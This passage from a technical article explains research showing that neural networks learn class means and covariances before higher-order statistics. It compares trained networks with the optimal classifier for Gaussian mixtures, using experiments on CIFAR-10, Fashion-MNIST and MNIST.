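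Their test with images has a similar limitation. Bae and Jeong searched for hidden vectors that would reproduce 10,000 MNIST digits while keeping the correlations required by the theory weak. They then trained a teacher to separate odd from even digits, also under a constraint on its correlations. The student's training curves approximately followed the equations after they replaced three averages in the equations with values measured on the data. But the teacher agreed with the true labels only 65.58% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Bae and Jeong report a trade-off between keeping the correlations weak and predicting the labels, so the student was learning a task that satisfied the theory's assumptions but only loosely resembled digit classification.

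### Networks learn means and covariances first

Deep networks trained on real labels are free to use any property of the images, and they appear to use the simplest ones first. The gradient for a single neuron suggests why. At the start of training, when the score is still negligible, a neuron with weight vector f and a smooth activation moves along the average of y·σ′(f·x)·x. Expanding σ′ around zero gives

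σ′(0)·⟨y x⟩ + σ″(0)·⟨y (f·x) x⟩ + ½·σ‴(0)·⟨y (f·x)² x⟩ + …,

where angle brackets denote averages over the data. For two equally common classes, the first term depends on the difference between their means, the second on the difference between their second moments, and the third on the difference between their third moments. Each term contains one more factor of f than the term before it. If the weights start small, the low-order moments dominate, and higher moments gain influence as the weights grow.

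Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, found that convolutional networks and vision transformers use the mean and covariance of each class before they use higher-order statistics. They built simplified copies of CIFAR-10, including a Gaussian mixture that kept only the mean and covariance of each class. They trained networks on the copies and tested them on the real images. Early in training, networks trained on the Gaussian copy did about as well as networks trained on the real images. Later, the networks trained on real images did better because they had begun to use higher-order statistics.

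Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the test by training networks on real data and testing them on synthetic data that matched only its low-order statistics. The networks learned to classify the synthetic data early in training and lost this ability later. The researchers also edited images from one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of a different class. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as the second class. The researchers also found evidence that language models learn statistics in the same order, with the frequencies of short token sequences taking the place of moments.

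Besides comparing error curves, these two studies test whether a network trained on images also classifies a Gaussian copy of them correctly. If it does, it must at that stage of training be relying on properties that the copy preserves. If it later stops classifying the copy correctly, the function it has learned has changed.

Seddik and colleagues found that a Gaussian mixture matched the features of fully trained networks. Their mixture replaced the features after a deep network had computed them, while the Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10 replaced the pixels, so the two results need not conflict. A network can use the third and higher moments of the pixels to produce features in which each class has a distinctive mean. A surrogate built from only the means and covariances of the pixels lacks that information.

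### Comparing a network with the optimal classifier

If the data really are a Gaussian mixture, we know the optimal classifier and can compare a network's output with it directly. Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, do this for two classes, A and B, that share a mean of zero and have covariances Σ_A and Σ_B. The optimal classifier chooses class A when

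β(x) = ½·[ xᵀ(Σ_B⁻¹ − Σ_A⁻¹)x − log(|Σ_A|/|Σ_B|) ]

is positive, where |Σ| is the determinant. (This β is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities and is unrelated to the strength exponent.) The rule is purely quadratic apart from a constant, so a linear network of any depth can't represent it. A two-layer network with activation z² and a bias on its output can represent it exactly if it has at least d hidden neurons.

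In Cohen and colleagues' first example, d is 100 and the two classes have the same eigenvectors. The i-th eigenvalue is i^(−1.2) in class A and i^(−1.3) in class B. A quadratic network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on 200,000 samples, reached a test accuracy of 91.1%, essentially matching the optimal rule's accuracy of about 91%. They also found that the network's outputs had a similar distribution to those of β(x). This is stronger evidence than equal accuracy, though two functions can have the same distribution of outputs and still differ on individual inputs.

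When the classes had the same eigenvalues and unrelated random eigenvectors, the task was much easier, and the network reached 99.9% accuracy. The formulas of Cohen and colleagues explain the difference. For inputs from class A, β(x) averages about 4 in the first example and about 158 in the second, where both classes have eigenvalues i^(−1.2). A moderate change in the eigenvalues separates the classes far less than a complete change of eigenvectors.

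They then asked whether deep networks also rely on eigenvectors. They estimated class covariances from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, comparing one class with the other nine combined. They trained a three-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, ResNet-18, to separate two classes of Gaussian data generated with these covariances. They tested the networks on data with hybrid covariances, which took some eigenvalues and eigenvectors from one class and the rest from the other.

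Replacing roughly a hundred eigenvectors with those of the other class changed the networks' decisions, though the exact number depended on the architecture. Swapping the eigenvalues did not change the decisions. Adding the class means back to the data made no qualitative difference.

Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained and tested on real images. To give a test image a hybrid covariance, they removed the correlations between its pixels and imposed new ones, which also changes the higher moments in ways that are hard to predict. The networks again responded to eigenvectors and not to eigenvalues, and the switching points were close to those for Gaussian data, especially for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on real images and networks trained on their Gaussian copies therefore responded similarly to changes in covariance. This does not show that higher moments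 had no effect on the networks, because the test controlled only the covariance.

On the hybrid CIFAR-10 data, the optimal classifier needed more exchanged eigenvectors than the networks did before it changed its decision, a difference that accuracy on ordinary test data could have hidden. Numerical problems prevented the same comparison on Fashion-MNIST. One possible cause of the difference is the small training set. Each class had 1,280 synthetic images, 80% of them for training, which is about 1.3 training images per pixel even for the smaller Fashion-MNIST images. With so few samples, a network can't estimate every eigenvector accurately, and it may learn to rely on the leading ones, where the classes are easiest to tell apart.
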